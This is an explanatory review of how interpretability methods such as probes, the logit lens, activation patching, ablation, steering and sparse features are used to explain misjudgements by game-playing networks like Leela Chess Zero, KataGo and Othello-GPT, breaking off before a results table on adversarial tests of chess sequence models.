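# Using interpretability to explain why strong game-playing networks misjudge specific positions

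## How a game network chooses a move, and what counts as a misjudgement

Leela Chess Zero and KataGo are open-source programs that play chess and Go better than nearly any person. Each uses a neural network trained on games the program played against itself. Both still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess position in which Leela's network gives a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that checkmates at once and 35.8% to a pawn capture that does not. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) shows that KataGo lets an opponent capture a huge ring of its stones while estimating its own chance of winning at above 99%.

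Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a trained network. To explain mistakes like these, they try to find where the answer goes wrong, which depends on how the program chooses a move in a given position.

### Policy, value and search

The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One part, the policy network, gives each legal move a probability, and another, the value network, estimates who will win. The two usually share most of their layers and separate only near the end. Their outputs can still conflict. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) shows a position in which an agent's policy network picks the winning move while its value network predicts a loss.

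*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes the policy's probabilities as a "first glance" at the board. A separate program, Monte Carlo tree search, then explores future moves in steps called visits. Each visit starts at the current position and follows a line of moves, chosen by a formula that favours moves with a high policy probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When the search reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated, the network evaluates it once, and the search averages the new value into every position along that line. When the budget of visits runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

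Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) note in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela's search scores checkmates and stalemates exactly from the rules, without estimating their value. A single visit to a mating move therefore establishes that it wins.

Without search, the program plays the policy network's top move. It is weaker this way but still strong. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo without search plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

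Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind language models, but its input is a chess board. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes an input with one slot for each of the 64 squares, recording which piece stands there now and, normally, in the seven preceding positions. Some interpretability work, including Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), uses a version that takes only the current position. To score a move, the network computes one list of numbers for the square the piece leaves and another for the square it reaches, and multiplies the two together. The program then discards every illegal move. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) added steps that feed board-wide averages and maxima back to every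 point, because local layers alone are poor at capturing facts about the whole board.

Sequence models receive a list of moves instead of a board. Examples are Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to continue lists of Othello moves, and Allie, a chess model that predicts human moves and that Monroe and colleagues compare with their own. Such a model can determine where the pieces stand only from the moves. Unless someone filters its output, it can produce an illegal move, which Leela's policy network cannot.

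### Training by self-play

Leela and KataGo follow, with changes, the AlphaZero recipe that Silver, Hubert and colleagues set out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The network starts with random parameters. The program plays games against itself, and search chooses the moves for both sides. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, written π, and when the game ends it adds the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

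l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the value network's estimate and p the policy network's probabilities. The first term pulls v towards the result of the game. The second is smallest when p equals the visit shares. The third keeps the parameters from growing too large. Suppose a search of 800 visits gives 600 to a capture, 150 to a check and 50 to a retreat: the policy target for that position is then 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06.

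The policy network learns to predict where the search will spend its visits, which is close to learning the best move but not the same. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) calls visit counts "only a noisy proxy" for the move that wins most often when no search follows. AlphaZero-style programs also add random noise to the policy at the start of each search, so that the search sometimes tries unexpected moves. Most of those moves are bad, and training on raw visit counts would teach the network to expect them, so Wu's KataGo subtracts most of the extra visits before training.

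The value target has a different weakness because each game supplies only one result. KataGo's main training run produced about 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, so on average about 57 positions shared a single win or loss. If a player loses because of one misread corner, the result doesn't identify that corner as the cause. Wu addressed this by having the network also predict who will own each point of the board at the end of the game, which ties the error to the region where it happened.

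### Terms from Go, chess and Othello

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling all its liberties. A group with one liberty is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and can't safely play into either. A group is dead if its owner can't save it against good play, even if its stones are still on the board.

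A chess puzzle is a position with one clearly best line of play, called the principal variation. Sandmann and colleagues count a puzzle as solved if the network finds all of the player's moves in the principal variation or reaches checkmate another way. A sacrifice gives up material for something better, and they count a puzzle as involving one if the player's material balance falls below its starting value at any point along the line.

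Elo ratings turn results into a scale of playing strength. A player rated R_A who meets one rated R_B should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

points per game, so a lead of 400 points means about 0.91. Ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest people, according to Monroe and colleagues. But a rating only has meaning within the pool of opponents that produced it. Miłosz and colleagues cite a chess network without search that earned 2895 against people in online blitz games and 2299 in a tournament of engines.

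In Othello, a player must place a disc so that one or more straight, unbroken lines of enemy discs lie between it and another of the player's own discs. All the discs in those lines then flip to the player's colour. One move can change discs on the far side of the board, so it is hard to tell from a list of moves which colour each disc is without replaying every flip.

### What makes a move wrong

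A misjudgement is a move or an evaluation that a trusted reference shows to be wrong. The reference may be the rules of the game, a proof, a much deeper search or the published solution to a puzzle, and any of these can mislead.

The rules are the safest standard for legal moves and checkmates, but they are less straightforward in Go. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website for the research, explains that KataGo passed before it had secured its territory. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules common in computer Go, a few enemy stones inside an area stop it from counting. People would usually agree that those stones were dead and give KataGo the game. KataGo lost under the rules in force, so the pass was a mistake, but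 it is a poor example of bad judgement about Go. Losing a ring of stones is much more troubling because it is a blunder under any rules.

Where a position has been solved, the proof is more conclusive evidence of a misjudgement. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares an AlphaZero-style agent with a perfect solver for Connect Four. The agent matched the solver on 78.5% of moves over 60 complete games, and no game was free of errors. It matched the solver less often on positions reached by random play, in 33 of 56. The solver scores faster wins higher, so a move that ranks below the solver's best move may still win.

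Proofs also exist in Go, for small local fights. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines seven problems from a well-known book. In two of them, the solvers found answers that the book doesn't give as correct. One was a sound alternative. The other kept the group alive but left it with less territory, which the book treats as a failure. The proof was correct, but it showed only that the group lives, and a Go player would also have considered how many points the answer was worth.

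For most positions no one has proved the right answer, so researchers compare the network's judgement with a deeper search. They often use Stockfish, a more traditional chess engine that examines far more positions. In the matches that Silver and colleagues ran, it examined 70 million a second, while AlphaZero examined 80 thousand. More search is usually better, but it isn't proof, because unless every line ends in a finished game, the search has to stop somewhere and rely on estimates of the positions it has reached. A deeper search with the same network is an even weaker check, since the original judgement and the deeper search may depend on the same faulty value estimates.

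Much of the chess evidence rests on puzzles because their solutions are easy to obtain in large numbers. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues used, the alternatives to the solution are much worse but don't always lose, so a network that fails a puzzle may still have a won game. Puzzles are also unrepresentative of chess, because so many are positions where a spectacular move works. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of a chess network further on puzzles alone. It made the largest gains in puzzle solving of any version in the study but lost roughly 260 Elo in playing strength. A high failure rate on puzzles is therefore evidence that a weakness exists, but it is a poor measure of how often the weakness loses a game.

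### Network, search or training target

When the policy network ranks a wrong move first, the network has made an error. The whole program makes an error only if search fails to correct that move. The mistake may also come from the training target, if the target favoured the wrong move and the network learned it accurately.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the training target or the network was at fault on 8,648 "forgotten" chess puzzles, where the solution is the network's top move at a middle layer but not in its final output. They ran the search that generates Leela's training data on each position to see what target the network would have received. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, so the fault was in the network. They then ran the ordinary engine. When it evaluates only one position, it plays the policy's top move, so it solved none of the puzzles. With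 8 positions it solved 53.7%, and with 2,048 it solved 99.1%, so search can correct nearly all of these errors. The puzzle positions had probably never come up in training, so the network would not have had the chance to learn from the correct targets.

KataGo's network and search together misjudge positions with rings of stones. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo 10 million search visits per move, and their opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

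Bad targets are harder to pin down because the network helps produce them. If the value network wrongly scores a good move as losing, the search gives it few visits, and the policy network then learns to avoid it. Sandmann and colleagues found 49 forgotten puzzles in which the target missed a solution that Stockfish confirmed, and most of these misses happened for this reason. Kong and colleagues found stronger signs of the problem in Chomp, a game in which players take bites out of a grid and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. On a 10-by-11 board, their agent matched perfect play on 47.4% of moves. When they added a perfect solver's answers to the training target without changing the search, the match rose to 100%. The same change in Connect Four raised the match only from 78.5% to 84.9%, so the target probably isn't the whole explanation there.

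### Where an error can arise

Between the input and the move there are five places where things can go wrong, in roughly the order of the computation:

1. **Tracking the board.** A sequence model may have the wrong disc or piece on a square, and then produce a move that the real position doesn't allow.
2. **Working out a derived fact.** The network has every stone in the right place but gets something that follows from them wrong, such as whether a group can escape capture.
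3. **Weighing the answer.** The network computes the right move, and other considerations outweigh it before the output. Forgotten puzzles are the main example.
4. **Completing a plan.** Some networks plan several steps ahead internally, without outside search, among them agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Such a network can begin a sound plan and fail to finish it.
5. **Correcting the result by search.** The search gives the right move too few visits, or relies on values that are themselves wrong.

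One mistake can involve several of these. When KataGo loses a ring-shaped group, the error seems to start with a wrong judgement about whether the group is safe, and KataGo loses games this way because search often fails to correct that judgement.

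## Methods for finding the internal cause of a wrong move

To find out why a network plays a wrong move, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes from the board position before it outputs a move. They can also change those numbers and see whether the move changes.

In a simple chess example, Black's king is on g8 behind its own pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and White can check it by moving a rook to e8. Black cannot capture the rook or block the check, so the move is checkmate. If a network gives this move a low probability, it may not represent that the king has no escape, or it may represent this and still give another move a higher probability.

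### Probes and the study of AlphaZero

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a fact about the position from the network's activations. They leave the network itself alone. For each of many positions they record the activations at one layer, and a program works out the right answer, such as whether the player to move is in check. A linear probe then computes

g(z) = w · z + b

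where z is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights and b a learned constant. For a yes-or-no fact, the probe converts the result into a probability. If it does well on positions outside its training set, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the fact.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in a network trained without human games. They took some concepts, such as king safety and threats, from the scoring function of the engine Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more. For most concepts, they trained each probe on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this at all 20 layers and at many stages of AlphaZero's training to find where in the network and when in training the probes began to detect each concept.

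Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, the accuracy of reading them typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. Accuracy on whether the opponent was threatening checkmate kept rising through the network, which McGrath and colleagues took as a sign that the network represents some consequences of the opponent's next move.

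The probe for Stockfish's overall score made its worst mistakes on a small set of positions. In 12 of them it favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore this because its search plays exchanges out, whereas AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate a position halfway through one. A probe can therefore fail to match a human concept without the network being at fault.

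Probe accuracy means little without a baseline. The input already determines every fact about the position, so a probe measures whether the network has put a fact into a form that a weighted sum can read. McGrath and colleagues compared their probes with ones trained on the raw input, on an untrained network and on random labels. Low accuracy may mean that the network hasn't put the fact into that form, or that the probe missed it. For example, a network could mark a capturable queen on whichever square it stands, and a probe restricted to few weights might cover only the most common squares and miss the queen elsewhere.

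A larger problem is that the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that concept methods like theirs "only represent correlation and not causation". In a longer preprint of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), they explain why it is hard to test for causation by changing the board. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so one concept can't change without the other. They consider changing the activations instead, but warn that this could push the network into states it never normally reaches and make the later layers incoherent.

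Later researchers did change the activations, and much of their method consists of ways to limit that damage. They also extended the probes. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, wanted to know whether Leela's network represents the move it would make after the opponent's reply. Leela keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each square, and a future move has to be linked to the present one, so they used a bilinear probe, which combines the activations of two squares. If t is the square where the first move lands, the probe gives every square y the score

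score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

where h_y and h_t are the activations at the two squares, U and V are learned matrices that reduce each list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. It then turns the 64 scores into probabilities for where the later move will land. A second probe of the same form predicts the square that the piece comes from. On puzzles that Leela solves, the first probe reached 92% accuracy, against 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network, so it wasn't simply working out the answer for itself.

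### The logit lens

The logit lens passes a middle layer's activations directly to the output head, the part of the network that converts the final activations into move probabilities. Researchers get a probability for every move at that depth without training anything or choosing a concept beforehand. If a checkmating rook move ranks first at layer 12 but another move ranks first at the final layer, the later layers have changed the ranking.

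This works easily in most modern transformers, where each layer adds an update to a running total and the output head reads the last total. The layers also normalise: they rescale a list of activations to a standard mean and spread, then apply learned scales and constants. Usually each layer normalises only the copy that it reads,

new total = old total + layer(normalise(old total))

so the total itself stays in a form that the output head can use. Leela's network normalises the total,

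new total = normalise(α × old total + layer(old total))

with α about 2.34, and does this twice in each of its 15 layers. Activations taken after the fifth layer have therefore missed 20 rescalings that they would normally go through before reaching the output head.

Sandmann and colleagues read moves from intermediate layers by passing each layer's activations through the remaining layers, with everything those layers would add set to zero. They kept the normalisation steps and their learned scales, recalculated the mean and spread each time, and removed the learned constants. Keeping the constants changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. To check that the resulting moves were meaningful, they had the policies from different layers play each other, and playing strength generally rose with depth.

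Another approach, the tuned lens, trains a small translator between each middle layer and the output head. Sandmann and colleagues avoided it because the translator learns to reproduce the network's final answer. This training would have tended to remove the disagreements between middle layers and the final answer that they were looking for.

The lens applies the output head to a middle layer's activations, which the head never receives in normal play, and shows which move ranks highest. It doesn't show why a later layer changes the ranking, or that the middle layer had selected a move in any stronger sense.

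### Minimal pairs

Most experiments that change activations take the new values from a second input. The best second input is usually a position that differs from the original in one small respect, so that the two form a minimal pair. In the rook example, removing the pawn on h7 gives the king an escape square, so the same rook move gives check but not checkmate.

Board games are well suited to comparing a position with a slightly altered copy, because a researcher can change one piece or stone and a program can check that the new position is legal and work out whether the old move is still correct. Changing a word in a sentence may alter its grammar, tone and meaning together, and no set of rules determines the right continuation. Monroe and colleagues also point out that treating each square as a separate input lets researchers attribute activations to particular squares, so they can compare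 the same square in both positions.

Jenner and colleagues generated their pairs of positions automatically. For each puzzle, they made a few hundred changed positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10%, and discarded any that noticeably lowered a much weaker network's preference for that move. This removed obvious changes, such as a pawn that attacks the square where the piece would land. They also discarded changes that made some other move extremely good. Of the remaining changes, they chose the one that altered the weaker network's moves least, hoping to isolate what Leela computes and the weaker network doesn't.

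A position with an added piece has no plausible history of earlier positions, so Jenner and colleagues first trained Leela's network a little further to play equally well without that history.

The choice of pair limits what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the method traces only the difference between the two inputs. If the two positions differ only in the h7 pawn, patching could find activations that represent the king's escape. It would miss those that represent the rook's path to e8, because that path is the same in both positions.

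### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from the network's run on one position into its run on another. The researcher runs the network on the original (clean) position and a changed (corrupted) version of it, saving the activations from both. The researcher then runs the clean position again, but overwrites a chosen set of activations, such as those for one square at one layer, with those from the corrupted run. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the researcher measures how much the output changes.

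A common score for the result is

score = (patched − clean) / (corrupted − clean)

where each term is the same measure of the output in a different run. Jenner and colleagues measured the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, although they reported the drop directly and didn't divide it. Suppose the network gives the rook move a probability of 80% in the clean position and 10% in the corrupted one, and patching one square lowers the 80% to 40%. The log odds are 1.4, −2.2 and −0.4, so

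score = (−0.4 − 1.4) / (−2.2 − 1.4) = −1.8 / −3.6 = 0.5

The patch accounts for half the difference between the two positions. A score of 0 would mean the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 would mean it had the same effect as removing the pawn. If the patch had raised the log odds to 2.3, the score would be −0.25, because the network would favour the checkmate more than before.

The score depends on the measure used. With plain probabilities, the same example gives (0.4 − 0.8) / (0.1 − 0.8), or 0.57. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the difference between the raw scores of the right and wrong answers, partly because probabilities can hide components that work against the right answer. They also run the experiment in the other direction, starting from the corrupted input and restoring clean activations, so in their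 version a score of 1 means full recovery.

Corrupting activations in the clean run and restoring them in the corrupted run can give different results. Suppose removing the pawn alters two components, A and B, and the network favours the checkmate only when both have their clean values. Corrupting either one in the clean run removes the preference, but restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't bring it back, because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough by itself, corrupting only one leaves the preference intact, while restoring one brings it back. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe corrupting as a test of which activations are necessary and restoring as a test of which are sufficient.

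A high score also doesn't show that the network computed the fact where the patch was applied. Replacing all the final activations always gives a score of exactly 1, since they determine the output. Even a small patch in a late layer carries the results of earlier computation. Researchers can compare scores across layers and squares to see where the information first becomes important and where it moves next. Path patching, a more precise version, lets the change reach only one chosen later component, which shows whether two components interact directly.

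Patching can still be useful when a network plays the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues used it on forgotten puzzles, where the correct move keeps some probability, and measured whether patching lowered that probability. If researchers can find a nearly identical position that the network gets right, they can also copy activations from it into the failing position and look for the smallest set that makes the network play the correct move.

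### Ablation

Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many positions. It doesn't need a second position, but the result is less specific. For example, zeroing the activations that record where the white rook stands would make the checkmate less likely, but would also disrupt most other moves by the rook.

Zero may also be a value that the component never normally takes. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for interpreting models that score answers, warns that zero ablation puts a network outside its usual range by construction. A drop in performance could come from that disruption rather than from losing the component's information.

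To test whether a removal changes the network's move only through general damage, researchers can remove very little and compare the effect with that of other removals. In a chess transformer, attention moves information between squares, and each attention head has a 64-by-64 table of weights for how much each square takes from every other. Jenner and colleagues set one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights to zero, then compared the effect with that of zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same head. If the single weight matters more, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

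Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on language models in which backup components compensated for about 70% of a removed component's contribution. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't normally use the component.

### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the network's output one way. In its simplest form the update is

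h′ = h + αv

where h is the list of activations at a layer, v the direction and α the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the opposite way.

The difficult part is choosing v. Sandmann and colleagues wanted directions for concepts such as king safety, so they first measured how strongly the network's moves favour each concept. For every legal move they calculated how much the move would change Stockfish's score for the concept, and averaged these changes using the policy network's probabilities as weights. If a quiet move with a probability of 70% raises king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice with 30% lowers it by 30, the average is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5. They then calculated the gradient of this average, which is the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise it fastest. Their update was

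h′ = h + α · N · g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient averaged over ordinary positions, ‖g‖ its length and N the average length of the activations at that layer. With α at −0.5, the push is half as long as a typical list of activations and points away from the concept.

A push that large might change many moves regardless of its direction, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the test with 50 random directions. For each of 200 random splits of the puzzles, they chose the best strength on one half and measured its effect on the other. They counted both the puzzles the network newly solved and those it newly failed.

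If steering outperforms these controls, then moving the activations in that direction is enough to change the decision, but the network may not have been using that direction when it made the mistake. Steering may change the decision through a different mechanism or affect several related concepts at once.

### Sparse features

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for, which also limited McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero. They broke the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, but couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searched for concepts that AlphaZero has but people may not.

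Individual activations are poor units for this because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. Sparse methods instead describe the network's computation with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Lin and colleagues used two such methods on Leela. A transcoder imitates the part of a layer that processes each square separately. It takes that part's input x and computes

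z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

The first step scores every feature and sets all but the K highest to zero. The second step adds up the active features' output directions to approximate the layer's output. W_E, b_E, W_D and b_D are learned.

Their other method, low-rank sparse attention, does the same for the part that moves information between squares. A feature's activation at square i is

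z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w · x_j)

where A_ij is how much square i takes from square j, and w · x_j is a single number read from square j. Each term in the sum belongs to one square, so a researcher can see where the information came from. In the rook example, a feature active on g8 might draw most of its value from e1.

Features start without labels, so Lin and colleagues guessed each one's meaning from the squares where it was most active, then tested some guesses against a written rule. One feature matched "the player's own pawn" perfectly. For another, which they labelled as a queen exchange, the rule held in 74.6% of the cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active in 49.5% of the cases that fitted the rule, so labels like this one are only approximate. Even so, three chess players rated the transcoder features at 4.15 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 2.05 for the network's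 individual neurons.

Lin and colleagues tested whether a feature matters by adding its output direction, multiplied by its current activation and a factor α, to the network's activations. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution. They recorded the change in each move's probability and the percentage change in every later feature. Connecting the features with the largest effects gives a map of how information may pass from the board to a move. The map describes one move in one position, and its quality depends on how well the sparse features imitate the original layers.

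### From a readable fact to an explanation

These methods support claims of different strength. From weakest to strongest:

1. Researchers can read the fact out of the activations. Accurate probes show this, if they beat the same probes on an untrained network.
2. The fact affects the output. Patching and ablation can show this, if the effect is larger than that of comparable changes elsewhere.
3. Changing the fact is enough to change the decision. This requires an intervention after which the network prefers a different move.
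4. The fact explains this class of errors. No single method establishes this.

Each step can fail even when the previous one holds. A probe might show that the network represents the trapped king in the rook example, even though later layers don't use that information. Corrupting the information might lower the checkmate's probability from 80% to 60%, which is a real effect but still leaves checkmate as the top move.

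The last step is the hardest, because an intervention can correct a mistake without addressing its cause. For example, steering a network towards moves that give check would repair many missed checkmates, whatever caused them. To explain the errors, researchers need to show that the suspected cause is present when the network fails and absent or weaker in similar positions where it succeeds. Correcting it should also repair new examples without spoiling moves that were already right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with ablation, testing on kinds of input held back from the original experiment, and patching unrelated activations as a control.

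## Illegal moves in Othello and chess sequence models

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello. Each move was represented by one of 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The network never received a board, the rules or the colour of a disc, so it could learn that C4 is next to C5 only from the games.

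Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on roughly 110,000 championship games between people. On new games, the synthetic version's top move was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship version's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games don't explain the low figure, because the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02% when the training set excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

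*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later trained seven language models on the same two collections. All seven had error rates below 0.1% on synthetic games, but their rates on championship games ranged from 3.3% to 13.7%. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% on synthetic games and between 21.9% and 37.2% on championship games. If each move had an independent 0.1% chance of error, the two-move rate would be only about 0.2%, so a low error rate on single moves can hide a considerable weakness.

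### Reading the board from the moves

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the error rate of about 27% for linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes (small two-layer networks) got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a form that a linear probe could decode accurately.

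The problem was the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

To see why the labels matter so much, let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is "mine" when s · c = +1. If the activations hold s · c, then recovering the colour means computing

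c = s × (s · c)

which multiplies two things that the network represents separately. A linear probe can only add them. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication, which is why it worked with the original labels.

The same coding makes sense for the network because the rule for a legal move is identical for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that take information only from the current player's earlier moves and others that take it only from the opponent's.

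### Changing the internal board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this board to choose its moves by changing the activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one square. Suppose Black is to move, C4 is empty, D4 is white and E4 is black. Black can play C4 because that traps the white disc between two black ones. If changing the activations makes the probe decode D4 as black, and no other line makes C4 legal, a network that relies on its internal board should stop predicting C4.

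Their update was

h′ = h − α · ∂L/∂h

where h is the list of activations, L is the probe's error measured against the altered board and α sets the size of the step. They repeated this at several layers, because later layers otherwise restored some of the original information. They then took the network's top N moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Without the edit there were 2.68 such errors per position on average, and with it there were 0.12. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could reach (2.59 errors before, 0.06 after), so the network wasn't just recalling similar games.

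Nanda and colleagues got the same result more simply, by adding the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut them from 2.73 to 0.02.

These experiments are good evidence that the board affects which moves the network predicts. But they all start from positions the network handles well, and they don't explain why it sometimes plays an illegal move.

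### A wrong board or a wrong move

An illegal move has two obvious explanations. The network's internal board may be wrong, in which case the move might be legal on that board. Or the internal board may be right, but the network may miscalculate which moves are legal.

Board errors seem to be much more common than illegal moves, if the probes are reading the board correctly. An accuracy of 99.2% per square means about half a wrong square per 64-square board, so up to half of all boards could contain a mistake, as a reader's comment on a related chess project points out (*99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy*). At Nanda and colleagues' 99.6%, up to a quarter could. The synthetic version of Othello-GPT makes an illegal top move in about one in 10,000 positions, so most of these mistakes must either be harmless or come from the probe rather than the network.

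For the championship version, by contrast, even the best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong, or about six per board, so an inaccurate internal board could plausibly explain many of its illegal moves. This version may also rely less on an internal board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work in which the model accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same position. When researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid.

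Cao and colleagues studied the synthetic version and sorted illegal moves into three kinds: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that trap no enemy discs, and moves that would be legal only for the opponent. They measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves, which can be substantial even when its top move is legal. This probability rose during the game and reached 7.1% by move 58.

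Nanda and colleagues' results suggest a reason for the rise. Their probes became less accurate late in the game, and from about move 30 the network often represented the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Near the end, most squares are full and a large share of the empty ones are legal, so the network may be using a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. But editing the board representation after move 30 cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still uses it to some extent. The late illegal moves could come from a less accurate board representation, the shortcut or a conflict between the two.

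Some evidence also suggests that the network encodes information about the violation itself. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds of illegal move. A cruder signal, based only on how far the activations move from one turn to the next, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. These results are correlational, and Cao and colleagues leave causation to future work.

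### Local rules and rare failures

Researchers have found many small rules in Othello-GPT, each covering a few squares. The network can't replay a game one move at a time, because a game can last 60 moves and it has only eight layers.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier work, a neuron in an early layer that responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron pushes the network's internal board representation towards "yours" on B4, C4 and D4. This is often correct, because a disc on A4 may well have flipped the discs beside it. But the rule doesn't depend on whether the line ends in another disc of the same colour as A4. If E4 is empty and the three discs belong to the other player, nothing on that line flips, and some other part of the network has to cancel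 the update.

Singh and colleagues looked for rules like this automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal.

They then tested whether the neurons do what the trees suggest. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons that matched one pattern to zero, then compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other. The probability of the legal move fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points in the first group and 3.1 points in the second. With ten legal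 moves, each should get a probability of about 10%, so 5.7 points is a large drop.

The difference was clearer away from the centre of the board. For the 48 squares outside the middle 4-by-4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases when the researchers removed the matching rule, and in 0.76% of cases when they removed the other rule. The neurons seem to implement fairly specific rules. But in most cases the legal move kept a good part of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

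If a network plays by a large collection of local rules, its failures should be concentrated in particular positions. The rules can have a gap on one diagonal near one corner and still work perfectly on the equivalent diagonal elsewhere, whereas a general procedure for flipping discs would work equally well everywhere on the board. Several rules that are each usually right can also be wrong together in an unusual position. Ordinary games would rarely reach these positions, so the average error rate would be tiny, but someone who searched for failures could find them easily. More training games should close some gaps but leave others.

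This is only a prediction about illegal moves. Singh and colleagues tested the rules by removing them but didn't trace the network's natural mistakes to particular missing or conflicting rules.

### Legal games that force illegal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such gaps in chess. They trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves, using six collections of games and four training methods. In each test, the transformer played Black and always chose its top move. An attacking program played White, could make only legal moves, and won as soon as the transformer broke the rules.

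Their strongest attacker looked one move ahead. For each legal move a, it found the illegal reply b to which the transformer gave the highest probability, then played the move for which that probability was greatest:

a* = argmax over legal a of [ max over illegal b of M(b | s, a) ]

Here s is the game so far, and M(b | s, a) is the probability of the reply b after White plays a. Each test began with ten moves from a training game, so that the transformer started from a familiar position. The table gives results for models trained in the usual way, by predicting what comes next in a game. The last two columns give the share of games in which the transformer made an illegal move.

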